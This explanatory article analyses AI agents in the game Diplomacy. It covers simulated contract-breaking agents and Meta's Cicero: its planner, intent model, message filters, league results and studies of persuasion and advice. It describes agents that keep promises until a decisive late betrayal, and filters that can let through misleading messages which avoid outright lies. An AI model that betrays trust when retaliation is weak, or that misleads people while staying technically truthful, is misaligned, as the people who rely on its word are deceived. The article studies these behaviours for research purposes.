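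One is the immediate gain from breaking the contract, which is the agent's estimated chance of winning with its best orders minus its chance with the best orders the contract allows. The other is a measure of the partners' power to retaliate. If the agent's chance of winning is *V*ᵢ and that of its strongest contract partner is *V*ⱼ, the measure is the smaller of *V*ⱼ and the chance that some other power wins (1 − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ). If the agent has a 55% chance and the partner 5%, the measure is 5%, because the partner is too weak to do much harm. It is also 5% if the agent has 45% and the partner 50%, because the two are already rivals for the win and the partner has reason to attack whether or not the agent keeps its word. If the agent has 20% and the partner 30%, the measure is 30% and retaliation is a serious threat.

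The Learned Deviator breaks its contracts when the gain is above one threshold and the power to retaliate is below another. To find the best thresholds, the researchers tried a grid of values. For each pair of thresholds, they played over 40,000 games with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents.

The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. In games where it broke one, it did so on average in turn 82 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 under Propose-Choose, and those games lasted an average of 101 and 110 turns respectively. It won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose. In a seven-player game, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of the time instead of 14.3%. The true advantage may be smaller, because luck alone would typically move the ratio of win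 rates by about 1% over 40,000 games, and these are the best results from a search over many settings.

The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, but this doesn't mean that breaking it raised its chances to 53%. It waits for positions where the gain is large and the opposition weak, so it was presumably well ahead already in many of these games. The 99.8% figure is a share of contracts, so an agent that makes contracts for a hundred turns and breaks one at the decisive moment will have an excellent record, even though its last ally lost the game because of it.

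### Why a promise holds, and when it stops holding

These results fit a simple account of why alliances last. A player who expects retaliation will keep a promise as long as

gain from breaking it < chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

In the Munich example, Italy gains 5.4 points by taking Marseilles. Assume that France is certain to retaliate, which lowers Italy's final score by two points for each year left in the game. With three years left, Italy would lose six points and should keep its word. With two years left, it would lose only four and should take Marseilles. If Italy could also reduce France to a single army, French hostility might lower its score by only half a point a year, and taking Marseilles would be worthwhile even with ten years left.

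So a promise weakens as the game nears its end and when the victim can no longer retaliate. In the simulations, the victim's inability to retaliate seems to matter more. Neither of the Learned Deviator's two numbers includes the date, yet it broke its contracts late. Early in the game, the seven powers are similar in size, one centre rarely decides the outcome, and almost every partner can do harm. Later, a single turn can decide the game, and some former partners have only a unit or two left.

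For retaliation to deter a player, the player must also expect it. A Conditional Deviator estimates its chances only from the position after the coming turn, using a value network that learned from games without contracts. It therefore cannot account for the agreements it will lose or for a partner that will retaliate. Sanctioning Agents beat Conditional Deviators but did not make them more honest. Only the Learned Deviator, whose thresholds the researchers tuned against agents that punish broken agreements, kept its promises.

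Kramár and colleagues say that people often play similarly, keeping their promises until one crucial breach late in the game, and cite the betrayal study by Niculae and colleagues. But that study's figures are for the age of a friendship, not the stage of the game, so they don't show whether people betray late in the game.

### What the simulations leave out

The agents have no natural language and can promise only orders for the coming turn. Turkey could not lie to Italy about Austria, and Italy could not reassure France with general talk of friendship. Many of the lies that players marked in the human games probably could not occur here. An agent also cannot explain why it broke a contract, or warn its partner in time that it needs its army at home.

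It is also always clear whether an agent has broken a contract, because the contract lists the permitted orders and everyone sees each player's orders. People make vaguer promises. If France tells Italy "I'll look after your western border" and then moves a fleet past it, the two may disagree about whether France broke its word. The defensive agents also never forgive. People sometimes write down the wrong order, so a Sanctioning Agent playing with them could spend the rest of the game attacking an ally that meant well.

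All the agents use the same policy and value networks, so a negotiator's estimate of how much a partner would gain from a contract is much the same as the partner's own. This makes it easy to find deals that both sides accept. It would be much harder with a human partner who judged the position differently. Kramár and colleagues also trained the networks only on the game without messages, so the agents' orders never adapted to a game in which the powers could negotiate.

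Finally, punishing a deviator hurts the punisher. In the example above, the Sanctioning Agent's chance of winning fell by three points, and part of what the deviator lost went to powers that had punished nobody. Each agent therefore has an incentive to leave the punishing to others, or to cheat a little itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, meaning that an agent could still gain a little by changing its behaviour. Agents that went on learning might gradually stop punishing, and breaking contracts would then become advantageous again. The researchers suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or systems for tracking reputation, might strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

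## How Cicero chooses its moves and writes its messages

Cicero plays against people, so unlike the agents of Kramár and colleagues, it has to predict partners who don't share its networks and write to them in ordinary English. It uses a dialogue model to write messages and a planner to choose orders. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in *Science*, explains how the two work together. In an online league, Cicero averaged more than double its opponents' score.

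Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes the process in four steps. Cicero first predicts what everyone will do, based on the board and its conversations. A planner then refines these predictions and chooses an intent, which consists of the orders Cicero plans for itself and those it seeks from the player it is writing to. Next, the dialogue model drafts several messages that fit the intent, and finally filters reject the bad ones. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits the orders from its latest plan.

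### Learning to write from a plan

Meta trained Cicero on data from 125,261 games that webDiplomacy.net provided. Players exchanged 12.9 million messages in 40,408 of them. The developers started with R2C2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model already trained on internet text. They trained it further to predict each message in the human games from what its sender could see, which was the board, the recent orders and all of the sender's own conversations. They also gave it a rating of the sender's skill from one to five. During play they set the rating to five so that the model would imitate roughly the best fifth of players.

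A model trained only in this way writes plausible messages that aren't connected to any plan. To connect them, the developers needed examples that paired each message with the plan behind it, but webDiplomacy has no record of what players intended. Their final orders are a poor substitute. If Italy writes "Piedmont is staying" and then takes Marseilles, pairing the message with the orders would teach the model to write "Piedmont is staying" when it plans to attack. Players also change their plans as they talk, so an honest message may not match the final orders.

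In the supplement to their paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they got round this by training a second model, the intent model, to predict two players' orders from their conversation, and using its predictions as the missing plans. Before training it, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, which they identified by estimating how likely one player would be to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The researchers chose the 5% cut-off, so it doesn't measure how often people lie.

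The intent model labelled each message using only the conversation up to that point. The researchers also added two invented messages, one from each player, saying "I've entered those orders." This made the model predict orders as if the two had just reached an agreement. An intent is therefore the orders that both players would most likely give if the conversation ended with that message.

If this works on Italy's lie about Piedmont, the message is labeled with an order for the army to stay there, which is the order a sincere sender would give. The dialogue model then learns to write "Piedmont is staying" when the plan is to stay. In principle, this lets the model learn from liars' messages without learning to lie about its orders. It could still learn other lies, such as false reports of what Austria said.

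The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages that they had matched with orders by hand. The first version of the intent model predicted the right orders for 77% of them, and the final version for 97%. Removing the deceptive turns accounted for the last four points of that gain, or about eight messages.

Two Diplomacy experts then rated messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations:

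| What the dialogue model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably better than an average player's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The experts were members of the team, though they didn't know which version had written each message. They also chose interesting situations, so error rates in ordinary play could differ. About 7% of the messages written with the intent still didn't fit the plan, which is partly why the developers added filters.

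### Why the planner stays close to human play

Cicero's planner grew out of programs for no-press Diplomacy. The first strong ones imitated human orders, and later ones also searched one turn ahead. In chess and Go, programs had become far stronger than people through self-play, in which a program improves by playing copies of itself. This works less well in Diplomacy because the copies can settle on habits of cooperation that people don't share. DORA, a program that learned by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did badly in the seven-player game among players unlike itself. The problem is worst for language, since programs that invented their own way of talking would almost certainly not arrive at English.

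Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined search with imitation of human play. Their method, piKL, looks for orders that score well but penalizes those that depart from human play. In no-press Diplomacy, it predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. In chess, a related method predicted human moves slightly better than imitation did, getting 54.3% right for players rated about 1900, compared with 53.2%. People also plan, so a model that plans a little can resemble them more closely than one that only copies them.

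*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then used a version of piKL during self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament without messages, with one program and six people in every game. Among the 48 participants who played more than two games, the two versions had the highest average scores. Cicero uses the same kind of planning but also takes its conversations into account.

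### The planning formula

For each player, the planner starts with τ (tau), the probability that a person would choose each possible action, given the board and the conversation. An action is a set of orders for all of a player's units. A neural network trained on the human games estimates τ.

Cicero could be tricked if it followed τ alone. In Meta's example, a player writes to Cicero, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the human games, people usually write this only after a real agreement, so an imitator may leave Paris even though it never agreed to. Brown and colleagues found the same weakness in their own network. It first predicted a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this, and the network predicted an 85% chance that the army would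 go to Belgium.

The planner corrects for this by assuming that players also care about their score. It looks for the probabilities π(*a*) that maximise

expected score − λ × D(π, τ), where D(π, τ) = Σ π(*a*) × log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if π and τ are the same, and it grows quickly if π favours actions that people rarely choose. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the pull towards human play. The best π has a simple form:

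π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) / λ)

Q(*a*) is the expected score from action *a*, as a share of the total. Each action's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values for all actions.

Take the deal over Munich, with Cicero playing France. Italy has promised to support the French attack and leave its army in Piedmont. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Italy has only two possible actions:

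| Italy's action | τ | Q | Predicted chance if λ = 0.05 | Predicted chance if λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour the promise | 0.9 | 0.15 | about 77% | about 43% |
| Break it and take Marseilles | 0.1 | 0.20 | about 23% | about 57% |

Breaking the promise is worth 0.05 more than keeping it. When λ is also 0.05, the exponential multiplies the odds of a breach by *e*, or about 2.7, raising them from 1:9 to about 2.7:9. When λ is 0.02, the same gain multiplies the odds by *e*²·⁵, or about 12.2.

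The prediction stops at 23% in the first case because of the penalty. If Italy always broke its promise, its expected score would be 0.20, but the penalty of 0.115 would reduce that to 0.085. If it behaved exactly like the human players in τ, its expected score would be 0.155, with no penalty. With a 23% chance of breaking its promise, its expected score is 0.162 and the penalty is 0.004, which leaves 0.158, the highest total possible.

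Whether the risk that Italy is lying is 23% or 57% can change France's orders. On the end-of-turn scores used earlier, attacking Munich gives France 21.4% if Italy is honest and 9.5% if it isn't, while defending Marseilles gives 14.9% either way. With a 23% risk, attacking gives an average of about 18.6%, so France should attack. With a 57% risk, the average is about 14.6%, slightly less than defending gives.

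Italy's Q also depends on what France does. Taking Marseilles is worth 0.20 only if the French army leaves for Munich. If France is likely to defend, Italy gains little by attacking, which in turn gives France less need to defend. The planner therefore works in rounds. In each round it recalculates each player's Q against the average of its earlier predictions for the others, applies the formula, and adds the result to the average. Jacob and colleagues proved that piKL settles into an equilibrium in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, counting the penalty as part of the payoff.

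In each round, Cicero's planner draws λ at random for each player from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The invented Italy breaks its promise about 12% of the time at 0.3 and is practically certain to at 0.001. Averaged over all six values, the chance is about 60% if Q stays fixed. This is meant to produce orders that hold up both against people who do what their messages imply and against people who go for the best score. The planner also raises every λ when the position is volatile, because the developers had the impression that people then respond less to small differences in value.

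A message changes τ, and the planner calculates whether acting on it would benefit Cicero, so Cicero has no lie detector of the kind that Wongkamjan and colleagues built. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, proposed ending a war with England, and its moves depended on England's reply. When England agreed on condition that the French fleet withdraw, Cicero predicted with 85% probability that England would withdraw, and pulled back its fleet and armies. When England replied with hostility, Cicero expected an attack and sent its fleet against Edinburgh. When England demanded that France also give up its positions in Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies on the coast.

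### Private conversations and expected scores

Cicero makes a separate prediction for each opponent, using only its conversation with that player. A network that takes no messages as input supplies the orders of the other five players. The predictions are separate because players can't respond to private messages between others. If Italy and France privately agree to attack Munich, a planner that assumed everyone had read their messages would wrongly predict a German defence.

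Those five may also be coordinating in messages that Cicero can't read. If Germany supports a French army into either Ruhr or Munich, the French army will probably go to whichever Germany chose. Separate predictions for France and Germany would miss this connection. Cicero restores some of it by drawing 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions and giving more weight to those that fit together the way human players' orders usually do.

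Every Q value comes from Cicero's value network, which Wongkamjan and colleagues later used to judge offers. Human games alone would have trained it poorly, because they supply only about 100,000 final results, and a game's result is weak evidence of how good any particular position in it was. The developers therefore trained the network through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Simulating conversations in these games would have taken too much computation, so the copies of Cicero instead started from human patterns of joint orders, which already reflect the agreements people made in private. In simulated games against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged a score of 32.0% with this network and 25.8% with one trained only on human games.

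### Cicero's own orders

For its own move, Cicero does not draw at random from the probabilities in the formula. It takes the single action with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log τ(*a*)

The second term again favours what a person would do after the same conversation, but only weakly. Suppose Cicero has made a promise, and τ gives a 90% chance that a person would keep it. The term then lowers the value of breaking the promise, relative to keeping it, by 0.003 × log 9, or about 0.0066. Cicero will therefore break the promise if doing so would gain more than about two-thirds of a percentage point of the total score. Even if τ put the chance of keeping it at 99.9%, a gain of just over two percentage points would be enough for Cicero to break it.

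This small term can still settle a close decision. In the example where Italy had a 57% chance of attacking, defending Marseilles was better for France by about 0.3 points. If France had told Italy that its army was going to Munich, and τ again favored Munich by 90% to 10%, the extra 0.66 points for consistency would make Munich the better move.

How Cicero narrows its options may make it slightly more likely to keep its promises. It collects up to 60 sets of orders for each player, half from a network that reads the conversation and half rated highly by a network without access to messages. It then keeps the 35 that seem most likely given the conversation. Cicero could therefore discard a profitable betrayal before estimating its value, because almost no human would commit it after that conversation.

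### Choosing what to say

Cicero's half of the intent is the orders it currently plans to give. The developers say that this makes Cicero as honest as possible and helps it coordinate, but can also give an enemy useful information. This approach also works less well when Cicero plans to attack the player it is writing to, because people seldom announce such attacks and the dialogue model therefore has few examples to follow.

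The recipient's half contains the orders Cicero will try to get the recipient to give. Cicero considers sets of orders that the planner predicts the recipient might give and that people might discuss at this point. On each measure, a set must be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Cicero then picks the set that is best for itself. The request need not be the recipient's best choice, but it usually can't be absurd.

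In an example on Meta's project page, Cicero played Austria and was allied with Italy against Turkey. Italy offered to support an Austrian move into the Aegean Sea. According to Meta's commentary, the move would have helped Cicero against Turkey but left it exposed if Italy changed sides. Cicero asked Italy to move to the Eastern Mediterranean instead, which tied Italy more closely to the alliance, and Italy agreed.

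An intent also covers both players' orders up to the next turn in which units move. To save time, Cicero takes these later orders from a model that imitates what people tend to discuss, instead of having its planner choose them. If Cicero promises support for next Spring, the promise is based on what a human player would probably plan, not on a calculation that the support will be worthwhile.

Another model decides whether Cicero should message a player. On its own, it would have sent too few messages, because it copied the average player, while the top 5% of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn. The developers added rules that made Cicero try to message every player at the start of each turn in the first two game years. Later in the game, it also tries to message a player when its first plan for the turn involves cooperating with them or attacking a shared enemy.

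### The filters

The dialogue model drafts more messages than Cicero sends. Some drafts make no sense, for example because they mention a move that never happened. To catch these, the developers trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from damaged copies. In some copies they swapped place names, so "Move to Paris" might become "Move to Picardy". Others had wrong numbers, misplaced negatives or explanations that a weaker model had made up. Cicero rejects a draft if any one classifier rates it as likely enough to be a damaged copy.

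These classifiers are strict. On the messages the developers used to tune them, they caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, although experts had marked only 24% as nonsense. They must therefore have rejected more than half of the sensible messages too. This is acceptable because the dialogue model can write another draft, and the filter shortened the typical message by only about 7%. In the league games, the filter rejected 53% of drafts.

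Another filter checks whether drafts contradict Cicero's plan. A network trained on human games estimates the probability of Cicero's planned orders with and without the draft in the conversation. If adding the draft lowers that probability by more than 0.005, Cicero discards the draft. The developers tested this on 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 of which contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) and rejected 24% of the other messages. At those rates, it would have reduced the share of contradictory messages from about 2% to about 0.9%. Both the catch rate and the remaining share are rough because the test included only 20 contradictions.

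A third filter targets messages that would reveal information that could hurt Cicero's position. For each of eight drafts, Cicero predicts how the recipient would respond, then estimates its own score if it carries out its plan. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, it discards the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks at random from the rest that pass the other filters. The developers set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When experts had a preference between an accepted message and a rejected one, they chose the accepted one 62% of the time.

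The last two filters push in different directions when Cicero plans a betrayal. Put Cicero in Italy's place, with a plan to take Marseilles. Italy would score 14.9% if the French army left for Munich and 9.5% if it stayed to defend. The messages and France's responses below are invented, and the table shows three drafts out of the eight:

| Draft to France | Chance that France goes to Munich | Italy's expected score | Filter for harmful information | Filter for contradictions |
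|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm moving Piedmont to Marseilles." | 10% | 10.0% | Rejects | Passes |
| "Piedmont is staying where it is." | 90% | 14.4% | Passes | Rejects |
| "Germany is getting too big. Good luck in Munich." | 70% | 13.3% | Passes | Passes, if it hardly changes the estimate of Italy's orders |

The filters tend to remove messages that admit the planned move or deny it outright, so the remaining messages are about something else. Italy tells France nothing false about Piedmont, but France may still go to Munich because of what Italy wrote. The contradiction filter compares a draft only with Cicero's own planned orders, so it may not catch a false statement about Austria or an earlier conversation.

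Simpler rules block insults, repeated messages and strings of very short ones. The dialogue model had also learned to invent details about its private life and earlier games, because people chat about them. The developers blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", to make this rarer.

### What ties Cicero to its word

Cicero's honesty depends mainly on tying its messages to its current plan. Its dialogue model learned from messages labelled with the orders they appeared to promise. When Cicero writes a message, it gives the model the orders it really plans, and the contradiction filter checks the result. In the terms of the first section, this is meant to prevent lies about Cicero's orders for the coming turn. It does not prevent broken promises, because Cicero may change its plan after sending a message, and no rule makes its final orders match its earlier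 messages.

Suppose Cicero, playing Italy, plans to support France and tells France so. Germany then offers a better deal, and Cicero changes its plan and sends its army elsewhere. The promise was sincere by this standard, but Cicero has broken it. A considerate human player might warn France. Cicero could too, because any new message to France would follow the new plan. But the model that determines when Cicero writes takes the conversation and the board as input, not the plan, so a change of plan alone doesn't prompt a warning.

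Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, said that all of its messages match its current plans but "sometimes it changes its mind" (quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*). Answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, the team also wrote that Cicero doesn't always do what it has discussed but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Critics dispute this, for example in *We Need to Talk About Cicero*.

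In fast games, Cicero's messages could lag behind its plan. League players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. The developers ran each of its six conversations on a separate machine, and only a message from the player Cicero was writing to could interrupt a draft. Cicero could therefore finish writing to France from a plan that a message from Germany had already made out of date. It also reused an intent for several messages in a row if no new messages had come in.

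Apart from the small consistency term, Cicero has little reason to keep a promise that no longer benefits it. Like the Conditional Deviator of Kramár and colleagues, it negotiates on the basis of one set of orders and can then submit a better one. Its value network estimates results beyond the coming turn and takes recent orders as input, so it may have learned that an attack on a neighbour tends to start a war. But its input doesn't include messages, so it evaluates an Italian move on Marseilles the same way whether or not Italy had promised to stay away. In the *Science* paper, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered messages only for their effect on the current turn and did not model how they might affect a relationship over a whole game. A human player has reason to honour an inconvenient promise for fear of losing an ally's trust, but Cicero takes that loss into account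 only as far as it shows on the board.

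## How well Cicero played against people, and how much its messages helped

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a league on webDiplomacy.net. Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell the players that a program controlled one of the seven powers until after the research ended. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they feared that players who knew about it would treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, some players had tried to find the program so that they could attack it.

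### The 2022 league

The league plays "blitz" games, in which players have five minutes to negotiate each turn. A game stops at the end of 1908, the eighth game year, and takes less than two hours. The league uses sum-of-squares scoring. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, about 132 per game, or roughly eight per negotiating turn across its six opponents.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, about 1.8 times the even share of 14.3%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the 12.4% average of its six opponents follows from Cicero's score.

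Forty games is a small sample, but it is large enough to distinguish Cicero's result from luck. In Meta's simulated games, the scores of an agent about as successful as Cicero varied by roughly 25 points from game to game, assuming the published margins are standard errors. If the league games varied as much, luck would typically move a 40-game average by about four points, and Cicero's average was more than eleven points above an even share.

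Cicero's exact rank is less certain. It had the tenth-best average of the 83 participants, but six of the nine players above it had played it only once. Of the 46 participants who played more than one game, Cicero came fourth, which Meta's announcement described as the "top 10%". Among the 19 who played at least five, it came second, behind someone who averaged 35.0% over eleven games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. The organisers ranked players by the average of their best three games out of a maximum of six. This rule favours people who play more games, and only six participants played five or more.

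Cicero was therefore strong against these opponents, though many of them were occasional players. Of the 82, 37 played only one game against it.

### How good the messages were

Nobody in the league wrote a message during a game suggesting that Cicero was a program. One player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but it didn't spread. Bakhtin and colleagues think Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed because players were in a hurry and people make similar mistakes.

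Some of Cicero's mistakes were obvious. In a test game against a member of the team, Cicero played Austria and asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice. Later it told Italy that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice". When Italy protested that Cicero had suggested the move, Cicero replied that in that case all was well.

Cicero could also argue well. In another test game, it played France and wanted Tunis, which Turkey, also played by a team member, refused to give up. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called them "impossible targets". Cicero then listed the fleet moves that would lead to Rome, and Turkey agreed. The team chose these examples, so they don't show how often Cicero negotiated this well.

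Experts judged that 12.7% of Cicero's messages conflicted with the state of the board and 7.1% with Cicero's plan, which journalists condensed to about 10%. *Meta's algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*, a *Science* news story reprinted by the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, quotes Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist who studies negotiation programs, as saying of that figure, "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap." The figure doesn't describe the messages that players in the league received, because the experts rated drafts before any filtering.

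Tests of the nonsense filter suggest that roughly 6% to 12% of the messages Cicero sent were nonsense, or about eight to sixteen in a typical game. The lower figure uses the rates the developers measured while tuning the filter, when it caught 90% of the nonsense. On a separate set of 362 messages, it caught 83%. If it rejected the same share of all messages as before, about 12% of those that got through would have been nonsense. So Gratch's 10% may be close to the truth after all.

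Cicero's first message in a game was often weak because the model had no conversation to continue. The developers inserted two opening messages written by human experts into the model's record, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, judges preferred the message Cicero wrote with this prompting in 73% of cases.

### What the talk added in Meta's own tests

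Gratch called the work impressive, but asked how much of the result came from the dialogue rather than the planning. The league results can't show this, because Cicero used both in every game.

Bakhtin and colleagues looked at whether talk changed Cicero's orders. They compared the plan Cicero had at the start of each turn, before any messages, with the orders it finally gave, and counted the supports between Cicero and another power in which the supported move took place. Cicero's final orders produced 2.6 of these per game. Its initial plans would have produced 2.1, and the orders of Diplodocus, Meta's program for the version of the game without messages, would have produced 1.6. The human players managed 3.5.

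Talking helped Cicero coordinate, but by only half a support per game, and people still coordinated better. The comparison leaves out a good deal of the messages' possible effect because it holds the other players' orders fixed, and those orders already reflected what Cicero had written to them. If a message persuaded Italy to support an attack that Cicero had planned from the start, the comparison does not count that effect.

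The team also ran 280 simulated games for each pairing of agents, with one agent playing against six copies of the other. In most of these games, the six were imitation agents, which copy the orders and messages of human players without planning.

| The single agent | Average score against six imitation agents | Average score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
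| Cicero, sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, with messages not tied to its plans and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Against imitation agents, Cicero scored less than half as much when it sent no messages, but what the messages said hardly mattered. It did no worse when they had nothing to do with its plans, and much better when it sent more of them. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate. The imitation agents learned this pattern, so they cooperate with neighbours who send many messages, which makes them easy to exploit.

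Talkativeness helps much less against Cicero itself. Against six copies of Cicero, the talkative version gained 1.4 points, about the size of the margin of error. People presumably fall somewhere between the two kinds of opponent, but the table doesn't show where. The league version of Cicero used the talkative setting.

### Cicero against people who knew about it

Wongkamjan's group, which later built the lie detector CTRL-D, ran two larger experiments for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. In one, seven copies of Cicero played each other 180 times, with three copies able to send messages in each game and four kept silent. In a third of the games, the three wrote ordinary English. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through. In the rest, the program replaced every message with a random one that the same two powers had exchanged in the same game year of an old game.

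The researchers then compared how many supply centres players ended up with. Messages about actions did best, but they gave players only 0.2 more centres than random messages did (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gave players 2.8 more centres. The researchers concluded that Cicero's results depend on tactics and hardly at all on communication.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The interval allows a gain of 0.9 supply centres, which would be nearly a fifth of the average holding. The comparison is also with random messages rather than with no messages. The messages went to copies of Cicero, which Meta's simulations had already shown to be little affected by how much other players write to them.

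For the other experiment, the group recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game, and ran 24 games with two to four of them in each. Cicero played all the remaining powers, which made 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats, and more than 200 hours of human play. Games usually lasted fourteen turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. Unlike the league players, these people knew that a program was playing, and the researchers asked them to guess which opponents were human.

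Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. With 59% of the seats, it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. Put another way, a Cicero seat won about 20% of the time and a human seat about 6%. Cicero also finished with more centres on average whichever power it played:

| Power | Average final centres, people | Average final centres, Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
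| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

The researchers think the gap is smallest for powers that have to coordinate fleets and armies carefully, such as Italy. But the samples are small, as people played France 14 times and England only five.

### Measuring persuasion

To find out whether players persuaded one another, the group needed to know what each message proposed. They used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that turns a sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom. People annotated 8,878 passages from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected, and about half contained nothing about moves (such as "Lemme think about your idea"). The researchers trained a program to produce these diagrams. It scored 66.6 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the human annotators, up from 22.8 before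 it was trained on any Diplomacy messages.

The researchers also needed to know what players intended before negotiations began. Cicero's logs recorded its plans, and the human players had to enter provisional orders at the start of each turn.

A player counts as persuaded if they give an order that someone suggested and that they had not at first intended to give. For example, if Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea but sends it to Sweden after England suggests this and offers support, England has persuaded Germany. When the researchers checked about 4,800 messages by hand, 81% of the cases their method flagged were real cases of persuasion, and it found 72% of all the real cases.

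Both people and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but they succeeded at different rates:

| Who tried to persuade whom | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| A person, another person | 21.1% |
| Cicero, a person | 10.9% |
| A person, Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero, another Cicero | 7.0% |

People were thus about twice as good as Cicero at persuading people. Cicero made up for some of this by sending more messages. It sent 6,960 to people, while people sent 2,276 to one another. If the 8% applies to each group, Cicero changed a human player's orders about 60 times in the 24 games, and people changed one another's about 40 times.

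It is less clear why Cicero persuaded less often. Its messages may have been worse. Its planner also tends to ask for orders that the recipient already seems likely to give, and a request that matches the recipient's existing plan can't count as persuasion. The method looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that two players reach over a longer conversation. The players knew they might be writing to a program, so they may have discounted good proposals that they thought came from one.

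Survey answers would fit that last explanation as well as the others. About 52% of respondents disagreed that they could make plans with the AI players, and 29% agreed. For plans with other players, 31% disagreed and 33% agreed. Just over half disagreed that they enjoyed talking to the AIs.

### Could people tell?

The group reports that players could reliably, if not perfectly, identify Cicero. Their guesses averaged an F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end. Even people meeting Cicero for the first time reached 0.77.

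About four of the six opponents a person faced were Cicero. If the F-score of 0.81 measures success at identifying Cicero, someone who labelled every opponent a program would do almost as well, scoring about 0.8. Players improved as the game went on, and those who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers, but in the survey only 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs.

This is consistent with the league results, where Cicero passed as human among players who had no reason to suspect a program. It was less convincing once people knew what to look for.

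### Cicero as an adviser

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, tested whether people gain more from Cicero's moves than from its messages, as they should if its strength lies in its moves. They used Pholus, a version of Cicero that watches a game from a human player's side and suggests the orders and messages Cicero would have chosen. They ran twelve games with 41 people, including experienced players and others who had never played and didn't know the rules. Cicero played the remaining powers and won eight of the games.

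Every turn, the researchers assigned each player at random to get move advice, message advice, both or neither. They then estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of centres a player gained that turn, allowing for the power, the stage of the game and whether the player was a novice.

Players with both kinds of advice did best. Move advice alone helped a little, while message advice alone came with worse results. Having no advice lowered results by about 0.05 centres a turn, or less than one centre over a fourteen-turn game. Message advice seems to have helped only when players also had the matching move advice, which makes sense because Cicero writes its messages to fit a plan.

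Novices accepted 32.6% of the move advice and 6.3% of the message advice, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. The message rates understate how much players used the suggestions, since many rewrote them in their own words. For example, when Pholus suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", one player sent the same question as a full sentence.

Novices did well with advice. Usually three or four players drop out of a game before it ends, but in the five games where novices had both kinds of advice, only one player did. Gu and colleagues conclude that advice can bring a beginner up to the level of a veteran. They also say it helps experienced players, but the analysis they describe gives one effect for each kind of advice across all players, so it doesn't show how much veterans gained from advice they mostly ignored.

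The effects are small partly because of how they were measured. Good advice in Spring wins centres only a turn later, when the same player may be getting no advice. The measure especially underrates messages, because a friendly exchange that keeps a border quiet for three years would gain the player almost nothing in the turn when it happened.

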